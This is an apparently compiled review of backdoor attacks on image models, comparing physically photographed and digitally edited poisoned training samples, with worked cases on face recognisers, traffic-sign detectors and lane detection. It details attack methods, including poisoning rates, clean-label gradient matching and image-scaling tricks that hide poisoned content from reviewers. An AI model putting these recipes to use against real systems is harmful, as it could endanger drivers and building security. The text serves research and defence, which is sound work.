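# Synthetic and physically collected poisoned samples in backdoor attacks, and what each costs

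## Backdoors, triggers and the ways to obtain a poisoned sample

A backdoor attack plants a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model during training, which then appears only when an input contains a pattern or object chosen by the attacker. For example, a company might replace its staff badges with a face recogniser at the door. The recogniser admits employees, turns strangers away and passes whatever accuracy tests the company runs. But it identifies anyone wearing one particular pair of sunglasses as the same senior employee and lets them in. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) described this kind of break-in in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* and trained face recognisers that behaved in much this way. Other glasses did not trigger the backdoor, though with real glasses the attack's success varied from one wearer to the next.

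The sunglasses are the *trigger*, and the learned response to them is the *backdoor*. The attacker plants the backdoor by adding a batch of examples, called *poisoned samples*, to the training data, without touching the software at the door. The attacker can photograph people wearing the real sunglasses, or make the pictures on a computer and need no real sunglasses until the day of the break-in. The choice affects what the attack costs and may also determine whether real sunglasses open the door.

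### How poisoned samples enter training

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the labels on a large collection of examples. In the door system, each example is a picture of a face and its label is a name. An object detector draws boxes around the things in a scene and labels each box. A car's camera system uses this method to find a stop sign in a street. A backdoor in a detector can change the label on a box or make the box vanish.

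The attacker's samples simply join the pile. If *m* poisoned samples join *n* clean ones, the *injection rate* is

$$\frac{m}{n+m}$$

so 500 poisoned pictures among 9,500 clean ones give 500/10,000, or 5%. Nothing about the training procedure has to change. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, write the quantity that training minimises as a sum of two parts:

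$$\min_{\theta}\ \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and ℓ for the penalty on a wrong answer. Each clean picture *x* carries its own label *y*, while every poisoned picture *x′* carries the attacker's chosen label *y*<sub>t</sub>. Whoever runs the training sees a single sum over 10,000 examples, with no sign that 500 of the terms serve the attacker's goal. Training can reduce the clean loss and the attack loss together. The model learns ordinary faces from the clean pictures. The poisoned ones show many different faces, all wearing the same sunglasses and labelled with the same name, so a model that links the sunglasses to that name reduces the attack loss with almost no increase in the clean loss.

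Papers calculate the poisoning rate in slightly different ways. In *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) and *Diversity Matters* (2026), poisoned pictures replace the clean ones they came from, so a rate of 10% on a set of 10,000 means 1,000 poisoned pictures and 9,000 clean ones. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) added poisoned copies and kept the originals, so adding 1,000 copies to 10,000 pictures gives a rate of about 9.1%.

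The count *m* reflects an attacker's effort more directly than the rate does, because each sample takes some work to make. Chen and colleagues needed only around 50 edited pictures in a training set of about 600,000, a rate below 0.01%. Wenger and colleagues reported needing a rate of 15–25% for photographed triggers, but their training set held only some 430 clean photographs, so the poisoned ones numbered roughly 75 to 145. The counts are far closer together than the rates, although the two tests differ in other respects, such as that the first figure is for glasses that were also pasted in at run time.

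Recent theory is consistent with this. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) start from a 2025 finding that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of malicious documents, however large the clean collection grows. They then solve a model of a single artificial neuron exactly to see how strong a trigger must be as the poisoned share shrinks. Cutting that share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong in a linear model, but only about three times as strong in a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do. In experiments with networks on small standard image sets, they also found that feature learning lowers the trigger strength an attack needs. The strength of a physical trigger, such as a pair of sunglasses, can be varied only within limits, so the result is mainly useful as a warning against assuming that a tiny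 poisoned share is harmless.

### Measures of success

*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The owner will reject the model if clean accuracy is low, but it usually stays high. Chen and colleagues measured 97.83% without poisoning and between 97.5% and 98% with pasted glasses in the training set. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Models with no backdoor can also score above zero on this measure. They scored about 10% in the ten-person face set of Wenger and colleagues, as expected by chance with ten labels.

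When the trigger is a physical object, the relevant measure is the *real attack success rate*, which is measured on recordings of the actual object. A model may respond to nearly every picture with pasted sunglasses but to far fewer people wearing a real pair. *Synthetic-to-physical transfer* is the extent to which a backdoor learned from computer-made samples also responds to the real trigger. Most of the disagreement over using these cheaper samples is about how well the backdoor transfers.

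### Two choices that the word "physical" runs together

The attacker has to decide how the trigger will reach the model at run time. A digital trigger is a change to the image file after capture, and a physical trigger is an object in front of the camera. The attacker separately decides where the training samples come from. A *collected sample* is recorded by a real sensor with the real trigger present, and a *synthetic sample* is made without recording the real trigger in the scene.

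The literature often uses one word for both choices. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls an attack physical when the trigger is an object and the attacker has no control over the digital input, which is a statement about run time. In the survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), *Backdoor Learning*, an attack is physical if physical space plays any part in producing the triggered image, and the same symbol covers triggered images in training and in testing. So "physical backdoor" can mean a real object at the door, a photographed training set, or the two together. With the sunglasses, the combinations look like this:

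| | Digital trigger at run time | Physical trigger at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Collected samples** | Photograph people in the sunglasses for training, then alter the door camera's image | Photograph people in the sunglasses for training, then wear them to the door |
| **Synthetic samples** | Make the training pictures on a computer, then alter the door camera's image | Make the training pictures on a computer, then wear real sunglasses to the door |

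Attacks in the left-hand column require access to the path between camera and model at the moment of use. Wenger and colleagues regard that as a strong assumption, and it is hard to see how most attackers would get such access to a car or door camera working in real time. An attacker who had it would have little reason to collect photographs, so the top-left cell is nearly empty. The more useful comparison is within the right-hand column, where someone wears the same real sunglasses at the door, but the model was trained on synthetic poisoned samples in one case and collected ones in the other.

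### Why make samples, and what can go wrong

Training treats a convincing composite exactly as it treats a photograph, so an attacker can add the trigger to existing images digitally and needs the real object, such as a pair of sunglasses, only at run time. This spares the attacker from recruiting, posing and photographing people, which for a large training set can mean taking tens of thousands of pictures. Yang, La and colleagues (2023) add in *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* that pictures of people or animals need approval from an ethics board, a burden that falls on researchers more than on criminals.

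The main risk of editing a trigger into pictures is that the model learns the traces of the editing instead of the object. Suppose every poisoned picture has a faint hard edge where the software pasted the sunglasses in, and no clean picture has one. The edge then predicts the attacker's label as well as the sunglasses do, so the model can fit the training data by relying on the edge alone. Real sunglasses don't produce this edge, so the backdoor may not activate when someone wears them at the door. A test on edited pictures won't reveal this failure, because those pictures have the edge too.

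Ordinary object detection, without any attack, gives reason to take this seriously. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) trained detectors on pictures with objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The pasting left subtle artifacts at the objects' boundaries that considerably reduced the detectors' performance. Rendering the same scene several times with different kinds of blending, so that detectors could not use the blending as a cue, raised average precision (the usual score for detectors) by 8 points over no blending. *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes* (2026) still lists mismatched light direction, shadows and colour at the object's edge among the well-known limitations of compositing.

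A seamless edit can also fail because the trigger is the same in every sample. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that backdoors trained with a trigger of fixed appearance and position become much less effective when either one changes at test time. Outside the laboratory, both change constantly with the light, the distance and the angle of the head. Photographs taken in varied conditions already contain some of this variation, but anyone making synthetic samples has to add it.

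### Recording, editing, generating, simulating

The direct way to obtain a poisoned sample is to put the trigger in the scene and record it. This applies to sensors other than cameras. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) concerns models that identify types of radio signal, and its attacker distorts the signal in the transmitter's amplifier, before any dataset exists. The evidence that this works comes from simulation. An attacker can also use existing recordings. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searched public image collections for everyday objects that appear alongside many other things, and showed that relabelling those pictures is enough to train a backdoor. The pictures count as collected samples even though the attacker did not take them. Wang and colleagues observe that the collection may contain no suitable object.

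An *edited sample* begins as a real recording, and the attacker inserts the trigger digitally. In 2017 that meant pasting a picture of glasses over a face. Wang and colleagues used a generative image model to insert the trigger at a plausible spot, such as a flower in a photograph of a dog. This is still an edited sample, because most of the picture is a real recording.

A *generated sample* is an image that a generative model produces entirely from a description, with no original to edit. Yang and colleagues study both techniques and explain that an attacker who has an existing dataset can edit its images, while one who has only a list of labels must generate them.

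A *simulated sample* is computed from a physical model of the scene, the trigger and the sensor. Simulation suits data that no image generator was built to produce. Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, attacked a system that recognises hand gestures by radar, using a small metal reflector as the trigger. Testing a real reflector at every position on a body was impractical, so they modelled the body as a mesh of small triangles and added up the radar reflections from each, with and without the reflector.

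### True and false labels

Any of these samples can have a false or a correct label. In a *dirty-label* attack, the picture shows someone else wearing the sunglasses, but the label names the senior employee. The model learns the association quickly from such samples, but a reviewer who compares faces with names will see the mistake. In a *clean-label* attack, the picture shows the senior employee wearing the sunglasses and is labelled correctly, so the reviewer will find no mistake.

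Clean-label attacks are harder to make work because the model can already get the answer right from the employee's face, without learning anything about the sunglasses. Early versions, which Li and colleagues describe in their survey, altered the pictures to weaken the natural features and make the trigger the easier clue. To collect a clean-label sample, the attacker also has to get the employee to pose in the attacker's sunglasses, whereas any willing friend can pose for a dirty-label sample. An edited clean-label sample requires only a photograph of the employee.

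### Where the attacker stands

The weakest attacker is one contributor among many. Bi and colleagues assume this attacker for radar, where data are so scarce that an operator has to gather them from outside sources. The attacker can submit samples but cannot access the operator's computers. A crowdworker hired to collect or clean data is in a similar position and may see only part of the dataset. Wenger and colleagues modelled this with an attacker who could contribute pictures for 10 of 75 people. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a company's data team, who can slip in a few dozen files.

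A dataset publisher controls much more. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who releases a "bait" dataset in a field where data are scarce, such as medicine, hoping that others will train on it. *3S-Attack* (2025) includes a less ambitious version, in which the attacker posts poisoned samples online and waits for someone to collect them.

The attacker with the most control is the outsourced trainer, whom a customer pays to train a model. This is the attacker in *BadNets*. Such a trainer has the customer's data, can edit any picture in it, and can also alter the training procedure, while the customer may have nothing to inspect except the finished model. A contributor has less control, because whoever trains the model can screen the contributor's poisoned files first.

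### The sticky note on the stop sign

*BadNets* also contains the earliest case of using synthetic samples to train a model to respond to a physical trigger. Gu and colleagues superimposed a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, on images of stop signs from a dataset of 8,612 American traffic-sign images, and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. They scaled the square to the sign but could not match its angle, because the dataset did not record angles. The detector they trained averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for one trained without poisoned samples, and classified about 90% of the edited stop signs as speed-limit signs.

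Then they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and took a picture. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. That figure is the model's confidence in its answer about one photograph, not a success rate. The test shows that a model trained on pictures with a pasted square can respond to a real note, but not how often it will. Wenger and colleagues later studied how often such triggers work, using sunglasses and a bandana that were pasted into the training pictures and worn by real people at run time.

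## Experiments that photographed real triggers for the training set

Gu and colleagues needed a real Post-it only for the test. In the same year, Chen and colleagues also put photographs of real triggers into the training set. They photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs of glasses, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses, which gave them 50 photographs with no digital editing.

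For each pair of glasses, the researchers trained the model on 20 photographs of four friends and tested it on five photographs of a fifth, so the test face never appeared in the training data. They then added up to 180 edited pictures to the training set, made by pasting faint glasses over faces from a public video dataset. Most of their results come from a mixture of collected and edited samples, so it is hard to say how much each kind contributed.

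The sunglasses worked better than the reading glasses. With 40 poisoned samples, half of them real photographs, two of the five friends passed as the target in every test photograph when wearing the sunglasses. The other three still failed in some photographs with 200 samples. With the reading glasses and 80 poisoned samples, every friend passed in at least one of five test photographs (20%). Chen and colleagues had seen a similar gap between pasted sunglasses and pasted reading glasses, and thought sunglasses might work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

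Chen and colleagues obtained one result from photographs alone. They repeated the test on VGG-Face, a network already trained on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities, and retrained only its last layer. One friend wearing the reading glasses was then identified as the target in all five photographs after 20 poisoned samples, which were the real photographs of the other four friends. With the network they had trained from scratch, 200 samples were not enough for the same friend to be identified as the target every time. Five pictures of one person can't establish a success rate, but they show that a few photographs can be enough to let someone who isn't in them use the backdoor.

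### Ten volunteers and seven objects

Wenger and colleagues built a dataset large enough to measure success rates for collected samples alone. They photographed ten volunteers with and without each of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. They used one model of phone and took the pictures indoors and outdoors, against varied backgrounds. The dataset contains 3,205 photographs, 535 clean and 2,670 with a trigger. The university's ethics board approved the work, and every volunteer consented in writing.

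Wenger and colleagues tested three common network designs, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, each pretrained on a larger collection of faces. They retrained the final layers to recognise the ten volunteers. For each object, they trained ten models, one with each volunteer as the target, and averaged the results. The table gives the real attack success rate at a 25% injection rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

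| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without a backdoor | 10% (100%) | 10% (99%) | 10% (100%) |
| Dot stickers | 100% (98%) | 98% (90%) | 96% (90%) |
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (92%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 99% (90%) | 95% (93%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 95% (97%) | 81% (94%) |
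| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 99% (100%) | 98% (94%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 58% (89%) | 85% (63%) |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers nearly everywhere. Clean accuracy barely fell on VGG16, but the stickers and tattoos lowered it by 7 to 10 points on the other two networks. Wenger and colleagues call the loss negligible, which understates it for those two networks. The sunglasses barely lowered clean accuracy on any of the three.

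These numbers are much better than those of Chen and colleagues, probably in part because Wenger and colleagues tested the backdoor on people who had posed for the poisoned samples. They picked the poisoned training photographs at random and tested on the rest, so the same ten volunteers appear in the sunglasses in both sets. Chen and colleagues tested their five friends on a backdoor learned from other people's faces.

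Wenger and colleagues ran two smaller experiments in other conditions. In the first, they used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a setting that was not in the training pictures, and the backdoor worked on 95% of the faces they extracted from the video. In the second, they degraded the test pictures with blur, compression and noise. The sunglasses and bandana backdoors often kept working even when this noticeably lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

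A third experiment used a yellow smiley sticker as the trigger on everyday objects such as mugs and backpacks. Attack success and clean accuracy both settled at around 90% once poisoned pictures made up a tenth of the training set. The sticker may not explain the attack's success, because the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a large public collection, while the researchers photographed the stickered objects in their own surroundings. A model could have separated the two groups by the camera or the furniture. Ruling this out would take photographs of the same objects in the same rooms without the sticker.

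### Why the earrings failed

Raising the injection rate did little to make the earrings a more effective trigger. At a 40% injection rate, they reached an attack success rate of 80% on VGG16, but clean accuracy had dropped to 75%. The tattoos were about as small and worked well, so the earrings' size was not the problem.

Wenger and colleagues looked for the cause with class activation maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. The highlighted areas were on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. A network that has learned to identify people by their eyes, noses and mouths makes little use of the edge of the head, and retraining the last few layers evidently does not change that.

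Digitally moving the earrings to the middle of the face raised the success rate on VGG16 from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck in the same way lowered it to 81% and 72%, respectively. Location therefore mattered more than the object, at least for faces, and an attacker gains little from photographing hundreds of people wearing a badly placed trigger.

The off-face triggers also reduced clean accuracy. The two-part loss from the previous section explains why, since training still has to fit the poisoned pictures. If the model barely detects the earrings, it can fit those pictures by linking ordinary facial features of the people in them to the target's name. It then gives the target's name to clean photographs with the same features too. Wenger and colleagues found that the models' mistakes on clean pictures did tend to be the target's name. DenseNet's clean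 accuracy was 63% with the earrings, so its 85% attack success rate probably includes some faces that it would have misclassified without them.

### From a rate to a number of photographs

Wenger and colleagues trained on 80% of their 535 clean photographs, which is 428, so at a 25% injection rate the number of poisoned photographs *m* follows from

$$\frac{m}{428+m}=0.25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac{428}{3}\approx 143$$

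The number of poisoned photographs needed for a large training set depends on whether the attack's success follows their share of the set or their count. With 600,000 clean pictures, a 25% share would require 200,000 poisoned photographs, more than a small group of attackers could take. If 143 were enough for a set of any size, they would make up about 0.02% of this one. The main experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it varied the number of poisoned pictures but kept the clean set the same size.

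Wenger and colleagues also tested the triggers with more clean data, adding 65 public figures from an existing dataset to their ten volunteers. The attacker could contribute pictures only for the ten volunteers. A quarter of the attacker's pictures were poisoned, and the target was one of the public figures. On VGG16, the sunglasses still succeeded 100% of the time, the filled-in tattoo 99%, the bandana 98% and the outlined tattoo 97%, but the dot stickers fell to 85% and the white tape to 68%. With many more clean pictures in the training set, the conspicuous triggers remained effective and two weaker ones became less so. This fits Seddik and Seddik's theoretical result that a smaller poisoned share needs a stronger trigger. In a few runs with up to 500 people, the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%.

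The poisoned share of the target's own pictures may matter more than either number. A set of 428 clean photographs of ten people has about 43 per person. Adding 143 poisoned pictures under one name makes more than three-quarters of that person's pictures poisoned, and anyone who opened the folder would notice. Chen and colleagues had some 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, or about 470 each. Their training procedure also drew the same number of pictures for every person in each round, so the effect of a few dozen poisoned pictures depended mainly on how many genuine photographs the target had, and hardly at all on the other half a million.

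Small sets of photographs are good evidence that a model can learn a real object as a trigger, and fair evidence of which objects work as triggers on faces. They are much weaker evidence of the poisoning rate an attacker would need elsewhere. Photographs of ten volunteers also cannot represent the range of people, cameras and lighting in a commercial dataset.

### Setting the backdoor off by accident

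A backdoor triggered by an ordinary object is likely to be discovered if passers-by can activate it with similar objects. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. They activated the sunglasses backdoor less often, 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

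Three of the ten volunteers happened to wear eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the model learned not to treat glasses in general as the trigger. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

An attacker can reproduce the effect on purpose by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects. For the bandana trigger, Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in five other bandanas, which greatly reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them. The injection rate does not include this extra work, because the added pictures carry true labels and do not count as poisoned.

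### Larger collections and the work behind them

The dataset of 3,205 photographs took months to put together, its creators told Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who report this in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*. Dao, Doan and Wong (2026) later collected a face dataset in one month, with ethics approval, and describe it in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*. It covers ten volunteers and seven triggers, with 3,344 clean photographs and 9,790 that contain a trigger.

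*Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, puts the collection at two months and 21,238 pictures. The difference is 8,104 pictures of false triggers, lookalike objects that should not activate the backdoor, which make up more than a third of that total.

Object detectors also require someone to mark where each person or thing is in every picture. A dataset released in 2025 for studying T-shirts that prevent a detector from detecting their wearer contains about 11,800 annotated frames. At 30 frames a second, that many frames would fill less than seven minutes of video, so the filming need not take long. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, however, so 11,800 of them are less varied than 11,800 separate photographs.

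Researchers need far more pictures than an attacker does because they compare several triggers and need pictures for testing, whereas an attacker only needs enough samples to plant one trigger. Dao and colleagues give the best figure for how few samples that takes. Their dataset had 12,675 clean pictures of their volunteers and 90 public figures, and they used 80% of these for training. When they retrained the whole network, adding 30 photographs of one volunteer in sunglasses, mislabelled as another person, gave a success rate of 99.5%. The injection rate was 0.29%, compared with the 15–25% that Wenger and colleagues had reported.

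This task was easier, however, because the backdoor had to work for one known person, whereas Wenger and colleagues wanted any of their ten volunteers to be able to use it. Dao and colleagues also measured success on all of the chosen volunteer's pictures with the trigger, including those they had used to make the poisoned samples. There are only about 140 pictures on average for each combination of the seven triggers and ten volunteers, so the overlap may have been considerable, and the 99.5% figure is probably slightly too high.

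### Correct labels and no trigger in the picture

All these attacks are dirty-label. Dao and colleagues also tried plain clean-label samples, which are correctly labelled photographs of the target wearing the trigger, but the attack succeeded 0.0% of the time on faces.

Their own method keeps the correct label and leaves the sunglasses out of the training picture. The attacker takes ordinary photographs of the target and changes each pixel by no more than about 6% of the full brightness range, so a reviewer sees what looks like an ordinary, correctly labelled photograph. The attacker calculates the changes so that training on these pictures affects the model in much the same way as training on mislabelled photographs of the real trigger.

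Dao and colleagues treat this as a case of *dataset distillation*, a technique for compressing what a large dataset would teach a model into a few examples. They compare three ways of doing it. *Gradient matching* uses the fact that every batch of training pictures pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Call the push from the altered pictures *g*<sub>p</sub> and the push from the mislabelled trigger photographs *g*<sub>t</sub>. The attacker adjusts the pixels to make this quantity small:

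$$1-\frac{g_p\cdot g_t}{\lVert g_p\rVert\,\lVert g_t\rVert}$$

It is zero when both pushes point the same way. *Parameter matching* compares the parameters after some training. *Feature matching* takes less computation and compares the network's average internal representations of the two sets of pictures.

The attacker still has to photograph the real trigger, because *g*<sub>t</sub> comes from pictures of the eventual intruder wearing it. Dao and colleagues used half of that person's trigger photographs, or around 70 for a person with an average number. The attacker keeps these photographs and never adds them to the training set. The poisoned samples are technically synthetic, since none of them shows the trigger, but making them requires the same photo sessions as collecting physical samples.

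In a second and harder test, the model had to distinguish 46 kinds of animal, and a cat beside a tennis ball or a phone was supposed to pass as a koala or a red panda. Dao and colleagues took 1,406 photographs of cats with three such objects, which appear at all sizes and positions. Each attack used between 26 and 30 poisoned pictures, less than 0.3% of the training set. These are the real attack success rates when the whole network was open to retraining:

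| Real trigger | Mislabelled photographs | Gradient matching | Feature matching | Parameter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 65.8% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Tennis ball | 73.0% | 75.3% | 59.2% | 26.9% |
| Phone | 56.4% | 61.5% | 32.2% | 2.2% |

Dao and colleagues conclude that their method can beat mislabelled photographs. When they retrained only the last layer, all three versions of the method did so on both animal triggers. When they retrained the whole network, only gradient matching did better, by 2.3 and 5.1 points, and results varied by about that much across the three runs. It is safer to conclude that gradient matching works about as well as mislabelled photographs and is much harder for a reviewer to spot.

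The success rates for mislabelled photographs provide a standard for judging synthetic samples. With 30 photographs, sunglasses, which sit in the same place on every face, work as a trigger almost every time. A phone can appear anywhere in the picture, and the same number of photographs makes it work only a little more than half the time. A low success rate for synthetic samples of an object like a phone would therefore not by itself show that the samples were unrealistic.

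The clean-label method also depends on knowing the victim's network. When Dao and colleagues calculated the image changes on one network design and trained a different design on the altered images, the attack's success rate never rose above 2.4%. Calculating the changes on four designs together raised it to between 87% and 94% for three of them, but only 37% for the fourth. The victim's design was always one of the four. An attacker can mislabel a photograph without knowing the network, because doing so requires no such calculation.

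### Photographs that already exist

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* takes a third route, relabeling pictures from public collections. If enough of them show beagles, retrievers and loafers on doormats, the doormat can become a trigger.

Such a set is hard to find among more than a million images. Emily Wenger, Roma Bhattacharjee and their co-authors represented each collection as a network in which every point is a kind of object, and a line between two points records how many pictures contain both. A good trigger has many strong connections, so standard measures of centrality can find it. The classes it poisons should seldom appear together, or the model may link one of them, instead of the trigger, to the attacker's label. The researchers therefore looked for a large group of the trigger's neighbours with few connections to one another.

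The researchers kept a trigger only if it could poison at least five classes, each with 200 clean pictures and 50 containing the trigger. They also excluded people and body parts, which appear by accident in too many photographs. The basic form of the search found 12 to 15 usable triggers in ImageNet, depending on the measure of centrality, including jeans, doormats, buckets and wigs. Open Images, a collection of 1.7 million pictures, yielded two to nine, including wheels, chairs and glasses.

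Backdoors trained on these pictures worked, though less well than those from posed photographs. With ten classes and a 20% injection rate, the Open Images triggers succeeded 68% of the time on average and the ImageNet ones 58%. Clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72% with Open Images and from 81% to 70% with ImageNet. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might well investigate a loss of 7 to 11 points, though the researchers call it small. Without the step that separates the classes, clean accuracy was only 58% and 59%.

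Some of the gap must come from the pictures. Wenger's volunteers all wore the same bandana, while "jeans" in a public collection covers thousands of different pairs, some half out of the frame. The labels are also unreliable. ImageNet names only one object per picture, so the researchers used another model to label the rest and set its confidence threshold by checking 20 images by hand. At the chosen threshold, those 20 images still had 14 wrong labels and 16 missing ones.

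The larger limitation is the choice of triggers. A backdoor that responds to any chair will activate in most rooms, and public collections are unlikely to include pictures of a particular company's staff wearing a particular pair of sunglasses. The method suits researchers, who need realistic poisoned data and can choose the task to fit the trigger. An attacker targeting a specific system would still have to photograph the sunglasses or add them to pictures digitally.

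## Experiments that trained on edited images and tested with real objects

Wenger and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could skip the photo sessions. They photographed the sunglasses and the bandana against a blank background, cut the objects out and laid them over clean photographs of their volunteers. They trained face recognisers on these edited samples at injection rates from 0 to 40%, with five different target labels. They tested the models on additional edited pictures and on photographs of people wearing the real objects.

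The attack success rate with real objects closely followed the rate on edited images, and both were high. Wenger and colleagues conclude that pasted objects can stand in for worn ones during training. The result also addresses the worry that models learn editing traces instead of the object, because real sunglasses would not have triggered the backdoor if the models had learned only the pasted outline.

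The conditions favoured the attacker, though. The edited pictures showed the same volunteers who appeared in the test, and the pasted image showed the same object they wore. Most of the photographs were well-lit and taken from the front, so the sunglasses sat in about the same place at about the same size. Wenger and colleagues' usual training procedure also flipped, rotated and shifted every picture at random, which gave the pasted objects some of the variety of real ones. They tried only two objects, both large and among the strongest of their seven triggers, so the test doesn't show whether a pasted tattoo or strip of tape would have worked as well.

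### Traffic cones and lane detection

A trigger on a road varies far more in appearance, because the car is moving towards it. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked software that finds lane boundaries in a car's camera image. This software outputs lines rather than class labels, so the attacker falsifies the lines drawn on the training images. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one fallen, in a fixed arrangement that the researchers could not find in ordinary traffic datasets. They pasted the cones into road images, adjusting their size to suit the camera, and redrew the lane so that it bent the wrong way.

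They poisoned between 20 and 100 of the 3,626 training images in a public highway dataset, an injection rate of 0.6% to 2.8%. They measured the effect as the angle between the true direction of travel and the direction implied by the detected lane. On 50 test images with pasted cones, models without a backdoor were off by 1 to 3 degrees on average. Four lane-detection models were off by 16 to 25 degrees when trained with 20 poisoned images, and by 21 to 25 degrees when trained with 100, so most of the increase in error came from the first 20 images. On images without cones, the backdoored models were about as accurate as clean ones.

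Han and colleagues also made a version in which the images and their annotations look correct. Training software usually shrinks each image first, and the shrunken copy depends heavily on only some of the original pixels. An attacker can alter those pixels so that the shrunken copy shows a different picture. A reviewer sees a correctly annotated right-hand bend with no cones, while the model receives a left-hand bend with pasted cones and the annotation for the right-hand bend. The attacker has to know the shrinking method or prepare images for each likely one, though most of the 21 open-source lane detectors that Han and colleagues checked used one of two methods. In tests on edited images, this version turned the predicted direction by 21 to 35 degrees. A reviewer who looked at the shrunken copies would see the cones and the false annotation.

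The researchers put real cones in front of two vehicles, a Baidu Apollo development car and a small unmanned ground vehicle. The models misread the lanes both in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one run, the small vehicle mistook a right-hand bend for a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees at the roadside. The models had learned the trigger only from cones pasted into images, so the run shows that the backdoor can carry over to real cones.

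Han and colleagues present the road tests as pictures and videos, with no count of attempts, so the tests don't show how often the attack works. The introduction mentions a success rate of about 96% on the public dataset, but that figure isn't in any of the tables. In the appendix, they call the conventional success rates "very low" and attribute this to the measure, which counts every lane boundary in the image even though the attack moves only the car's own lane.

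*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate for real cones. The researchers inserted their training triggers with a generative image model, then photographed two types of cone at four closed-road sites, by day and by night. On 100 such photographs, the attack, which shifts the detected lanes sideways, had a 57% success rate. The paper defines this rate as the share of lane points that landed where the attacker wanted them, so it is not the share of photographs on which the attack succeeded.

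The same attack on the same model had a 74% success rate in tests on edited images, but the trigger in those tests was a patch of mud. The 17-point difference may therefore reflect the change of trigger as well as the change from edited images to real objects. Liao and colleagues expected some loss because the model had never trained on pictures from the test sites. Adding artificial rain, blur or obstructions to the 100 photographs lowered the rate from 57% to between 45% and 49%. They call these drops slight, though the attack lost between a seventh and a fifth of its success rate.

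### The case against pasting

The clearest contrary finding is that the usual method of digital poisoning, which works on classifiers, does not produce effective real-world attacks on object detectors. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reported this in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They tested several detectors on traffic signs and vehicles, using videos they recorded from moving cars and drones with physical triggers in the scene.

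They then built their own attack, called MORPHING. According to *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), the attacker keeps a stock of pictures of physical triggers, divides each training scene into a grid, and adds objects carrying the trigger to empty squares. One set of photographs can thus supply many scenes. The results are edited samples because nobody photographed the trigger in those scenes, although the pictures of the trigger are real photographs.

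Pasting photographed objects into training scenes keeps some of the benefits of photography with much less work. When a sign is photographed with a sticker on it, the shadows, colours and blur where the two meet are already right. Pasting the whole sign into a street puts the artificial edge at the sign's border instead. However, Dunnett and colleagues point out that the attacker must assemble a stock of objects and needs training scenes with enough empty space to hold them.

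Doan and colleagues report that MORPHING was "remarkably successful" with physical triggers. In some of the videos they released, the trigger makes a detector label give-way and 80 km/h signs as 110 km/h signs, and cars as motorcycles. In others, the attack makes the detector miss stop signs and T-junction signs.

### Edited signs against real signs

Dunnett and colleagues used Doan's real signs to compare several attacks under the same conditions. They trained four detectors of different designs (FCOS, Faster R-CNN, DINO and YOLOv5) on a large public set of street photographs, pasting a blue square onto some of the signs. They tested each detector on edited signs it had not seen and on real signs that carried a blue square.

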